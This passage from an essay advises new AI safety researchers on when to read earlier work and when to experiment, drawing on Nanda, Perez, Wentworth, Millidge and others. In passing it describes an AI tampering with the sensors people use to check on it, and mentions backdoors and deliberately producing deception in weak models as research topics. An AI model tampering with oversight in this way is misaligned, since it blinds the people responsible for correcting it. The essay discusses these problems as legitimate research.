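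A controlled trial supports the first part of this advice. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers complete tasks with a Python library they didn't know, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill that took up much of Ziegler's six weeks. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average. Participants who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score much better than those who had it do the work, but they chose how to use it, so stronger programmers may have asked for more explanations. The trial also covered only one short session, and nobody knows whether the gap would persist over a month of projects.

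AI help also makes speed a weaker sign of skill. Nanda told Wiblin in July 2025 that language models were pretty good at junior-level work and quite bad at expert work. Much of the coding in a mini-project is junior-level. Perez gave implementation speed 45 points in 2024, but a newcomer today could be fast without having learned much about implementation.

Choosing a good project is closer to expert work. A beginner without a mentor can ask a model for ideas, but may not be able to tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. Faster coding might still help a beginner develop taste, because someone who finishes three projects in the time one used to take sees more of their choices succeed or fail. To learn from this, they would have to make the choices themselves and write down what they expect before the agent runs anything. No one has tested whether people who work this way learn to choose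 better.

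## When reading or theory should come first

A newcomer who doesn't know the earlier work may choose a project that somebody finished years ago. Critics also worry that people who experiment early tend to choose problems that are easy to experiment on.

### Repeating known work

In mechanistic interpretability, the complaint about repeated work comes mostly from researchers in natural language processing (NLP). As Saphra and Wiegreffe recount in *Mechanistic?* (2024), NLP researchers were analysing the insides of language-processing networks by 2016 and held their first workshop on this in 2018. Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for work on image models, and the group around him turned to language models in 2021. Many who followed came from outside machine learning, some through MATS. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums and chat servers,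 and many NLP researchers didn't know the community existed.

Nanda considers activation patching one of four essential techniques. In a 2022 guide he attributed it to a paper from that year, but two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. The misattribution does little harm in itself, but a learner who traces the method back only to 2022 will miss whatever the earlier groups learned about using it. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular guides often start their reading with work from 2021 or 2022, and two of the three examples they give involve Nanda.

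Not knowing the older work on linear probes could do a beginner more harm. In 2023 the NLP researcher Jacob Andreas joked on Twitter that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". NLP researchers had already found by 2019 that in badly designed experiments, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random word representations than from trained ones. One check is to train the same probe on labels assigned to words at random, which it can learn only by memorising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe identifies parts of speech with 92% accuracy and learns the random labels with 88%. The 92% is then weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech, but a beginner who had never heard of the check might publish the result.

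Stephen Casper made a similar complaint about renamed ideas in a twelve-part series on interpretability. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as cats and car bonnets. Safety researchers explain this by "superposition", meaning that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Other researchers had long studied a closely related problem as "disentanglement". Casper accepts that restating an old idea can be productive, but he thinks that here it caused "generational confusion and insularity" and a lot of redundant work.

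These critics are mainly addressing the field rather than beginners. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention the guides in a footnote. Casper wanted the whole safety community to change its priorities, though he thought the change was more urgent because so many junior people were joining. Established researchers also overlook earlier work. Yonatan Belinkov complained that a 2023 paper co-written by Dan Hendrycks, a well-known safety researcher, ignored about five years of relevant work. More reading would not necessarily have helped, since someone could read every post on the alignment forums and still miss the NLP literature. None of the critics counted duplicated projects, so it is unclear how much effort the field has wasted.

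Nanda agrees with much of this. He told newcomers in 2025 that repeating past work by accident is a common mistake in interpretability, though he doesn't object to deliberate replication. He said they have little excuse for the mistake now that language models can search the literature for them. He also tells learners not to worry about novelty in mini-projects, but to start caring about it as their projects grow.

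A literature search makes more sense before a two-week sprint than before a one-day project. Suppose one project idea in ten has already been done, and an hour's search would reveal it. Before an 80-hour sprint, the search saves eight hours on average. Before a one-day project, it saves 48 minutes, which is less than the hour it takes, and a learner who unknowingly repeats a result still gets the practice. But a search can miss work that uses different words, so someone looking for earlier work on superposition should also ask a language model what other fields have called the same idea.

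Reading has its own risks. According to Nanda, people who catch up through older papers often start on topics the field has since abandoned, because they can't tell from the papers that interest has faded. His examples include small models trained on artificial tasks, which he used to study, and minor improvements to sparse autoencoders. He also warns that many papers are misleading or false, and is sure that at least one he co-authored in the previous year or two is substantially false.

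For an overview, he suggests *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which has more than twenty authors, including him and Casper. He advises readers not to defer to it too much, because opinionated researchers wrote their own sections. For people with little time, his *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* shows which parts of each paper to study and which to skim.

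### When Perez reads papers

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez says that reading papers is generally not very important, because researchers learn more from running their own experiments. He makes three exceptions:

- Someone starting a new project needs to learn what others have done, so as to see where they can contribute, and may pick up useful methods.
- When a really relevant paper comes out in the middle of a project, the researcher should read it closely.
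- Some areas have a lot of earlier work that is actually relevant. His examples are adversarial robustness, which is about making models withstand inputs designed to make them fail, and backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

The exception for new projects is broad, since every project is new at some point. Someone who starts a mini-project every week would have a reason to read every week. So Perez disagrees with the critics less than his general rule suggests.

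He keeps most of this reading short. He usually recommends reading only the title, abstract and first figure of loosely related work, but all of a paper directly on the topic, perhaps including parts of the appendix. He considers such directly relevant papers rare because few people work on the same alignment problems, and he tells junior researchers that someone will almost never have beaten them to a result.

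That may be true of the experiments on language models that Perez supervises. The assumption is less safe for interpretability, which he explicitly leaves out of his criteria for collaborators. He also says that talking to people is often better than reading because they can point to related projects, but a beginner working alone may have nobody to ask.

### The pull of easy problems

One objection to early experiments is that they steer people away from the hard problems, and more reading wouldn't answer it. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, posted in December 2024, John Wentworth compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

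Wentworth imagines a different Alice and Bob from Soares's, two newcomers who each spend a few months on a problem, perhaps at MATS. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on anything likely to decide whether alignment succeeds, but this is much harder to measure than his output.

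A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose 50 newcomers start on tractable problems and 50 on hard ones. Every six months, 20% of the people on tractable problems and 80% of those on hard ones give up. After a year, 32 people are left on the tractable problems and 2 on the hard ones, although the newcomers had no preference at the start. Wentworth points out that this selection happens whether or not the easy problems are the right ones to work on.

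The feedback that helps beginners learn quickly could therefore also determine which problems they stay with. Nanda's rule for longer projects is to consider moving on after two days without learning anything new. Alice could pass that test, since she learned a lot about why her problem is hard. But a beginner may find it easier to count new plots than to notice that they understand an obstacle better.

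Wentworth also thinks people avoid hard problems without noticing. His third newcomer, Carol, realises that an AI might tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, so that nobody would see anything wrong. She briefly wonders how to manage without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to start, and returns to an easier version of the problem. She can then find many justifications, such as that the easier version is a useful step.

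His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, though they don't need the degree, and he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He has tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. For anyone who wants to work on the problems he has in mind, this contradicts the advice to spend a month on the basics.

The post is mostly about the field's priorities and recruitment, and its evidence is Wentworth's own experience. He assumes that most researchers are working on the wrong things and links to his arguments elsewhere. In a later review on LessWrong, where he published the post, one reader replied that much of what he calls searching under the streetlight is a sensible preference for tractable problems, and that he was wrong about the technical backgrounds of MATS fellows. Another reader found the account of Carol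 insightful but thought that people with good research taste could do great work by following their curiosity.

MATS shows signs of this pressure. In a discussion of the programme in late 2025, one of its organisers described a growing shift from theoretical to empirical mentors and research agendas. He thought it was good that fellows were spending more time on experiments than on reading about AI safety strategy. A mentor in the same discussion said that fellows' careers benefit most from projects that are easy to show to others, even when the mentor would rather they spent the time thinking. He had started choosing fellows who would be happy to spend it thinking.

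### Who works on aligning superintelligence

In June 2026 two people working in AI safety posted *PSA*, which claimed that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. The exceptions they listed were the Alignment Research Center (ARC), parts of Google DeepMind, some individuals and probably a newly announced group called Sequent. They didn't count most work on evaluating models, controlling them and studying how they become misaligned. They took no position on whether this division of effort was a mistake, and neither of them worked on alignment by their own definition. They later called their original title unnecessarily provocative and said they weren't confident about which work should count.

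Several commenters thought the claim was overstated. One estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work, which is fewer than many would guess but many more than almost nobody. This commenter thought ARC was doing some of the most promising work on methods meant to hold at any level of capability, but that it would be a huge mistake to conclude that incremental work doesn't help. Another asked why ARC's ambitious form of interpretability counted when work that builds on current interpretability did not.

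Much of this dispute is about definitions. If alignment includes making today's models do what people intend, many people work on it. That answers *PSA* but not Wentworth, who could accept the figure of a few hundred and still think most of them are working on the wrong problems.

The critics don't agree on which problems are hard, either. Wentworth uses debate as his example of an easy problem, but *PSA* counts some of Google DeepMind's work on debate as direct work on superintelligence. Neither post gives newcomers a reliable list of neglected problems, and *PSA* doesn't explain how to prepare to work on one.

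### Reasoning without experiments

In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), Wentworth guessed that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning start by suggesting some version of training an AI to help align AI. He also guessed that most newcomers need about five years to reach plausibly useful work. He expected slower progress from people who are absorbed in the details of one approach and seldom ask whether it is the right one.

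His remedy was mainly argument rather than reading. Newcomers propose a plan, then they and their peers look for ways it could fail. He tried this with about a dozen MATS participants in 2022 and thought the programme had saved the typical participant around three years. He called this impression very tentative, and he was judging his own teaching by how good the participants' ideas seemed to him.

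Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied that the common first ideas were entire research topics, not bad ideas. Radford Neal worried that newcomers would learn to accept experienced people's reasons for rejecting an idea, when the field might need somebody who sees that one of those reasons is wrong. He thought it was easier to question a dismissal in a paper than one from a mentor in conversation, an argument for reading that the other critics don't make.

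Quintin Pope objected to the method itself. He thought alignment researchers dismissed ideas too quickly and often for the wrong reasons, because it is nearly impossible to reason correctly without experiments. For example, he agreed that rewarding an AI agent for making people smile was a terrible idea and would probably fail, but he had seen no clear explanation of why it was certain to fail. Wentworth answered that nobody can prove such things in such a young field, and that most people should drop an idea once it looks unlikely to work.

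Beren Millidge has made a longer case for experiments, which is also about the field's methods rather than how to train new researchers. Each step of an argument can lead to many possible next steps, and without new evidence a wrong one can go unnoticed. If each step independently has a 90% chance of being right, a ten-step argument has only about a 35% chance of having no wrong steps. Millidge also argues from history that practice usually comes before theory. Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine in 1712 and James Watt greatly improved the design in the 1760s, but Sadi Carnot didn't work out the theoretical limits of such engines until the 1820s.

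Millidge allows one major exception, Einstein's theory of relativity. Commenters on *PSA* argued over others. One thought that physicists could still have built the atomic bomb if experiments had been extremely expensive, at perhaps 10 to 100 times the cost, but that no realistic amount of trial and error would have produced it without theory. Another replied that the bomb's designers had needed measurements they couldn't derive from theory.

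The historical cases don't settle whether lessons from today's models will hold for much more capable ones. Millidge concedes that the outlook is poor if those lessons don't hold and people can't safely contain a superintelligence long enough to study it. He suggests deliberately producing deception and other misaligned behaviour in models too weak to be dangerous, then using the results to build a more general theory. A newcomer interested in the hard problems could start with a small experiment like this, as long as they can say what the result would imply for a stronger model.

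### Writing before reading

Alexey Guzey disagrees with the critics who want more reading. In *AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry*, he tells newcomers to "discard history, stop reading the literature, and think for yourself". He expects most earlier alignment work to prove as irrelevant as alchemy was to chemistry. He recommends that newcomers set a timer for an hour each day and write down every thought they have about alignment, and that they read other people's work only when they have nothing left to write.

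Newcomers who follow this advice still do the reading eventually. But if Wentworth is right about how newcomers think, most of the documents they write beforehand will contain the same few ideas. Guzey's own reason for optimism also came from a paper, by Collin Burns and colleagues, on finding out what a language model "believes" without human labels. Their method is a kind of probe, so anyone who wanted to build on it would need to read the older literature on how probes mislead. Still, writing first takes only an hour and gives the newcomer something to compare with earlier work.

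### What to do first in each kind of work

Olsson pointed out in 2018 that AI safety is many fields that need different skills, so no single order of reading and experimenting suits everyone. The suggestions below for interpretability and experiments on language models mostly follow Nanda and Perez. The timings for robustness and theory are rough inferences from what Perez, Olsson and Wentworth say about that work.

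| Kind of work | What to read first | How soon to experiment | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | One paper in full and a skim of the field; before a longer project, a search that includes older NLP work | Within the first month, alongside tutorials | Experiments can take minutes, but older work explains which controls they need |
| Experiments on language models | Abstracts and first figures of related papers, and all of any paper directly on the topic | On the first day, by sending messages to a chat model | A few dozen messages can show whether an idea is worth pursuing |
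| Robustness | The main attacks and defences, and how researchers test them | Within weeks, starting with a replication of a known attack | Much of the earlier work is directly relevant, and the field has agreed tools |
| Theory | The relevant mathematics and the known objections to existing proposals | When an experiment could distinguish between two ideas; until then, write proposals and ask peers to find the flaws | Preparation may take years, and it is often unclear what result would count as an answer |
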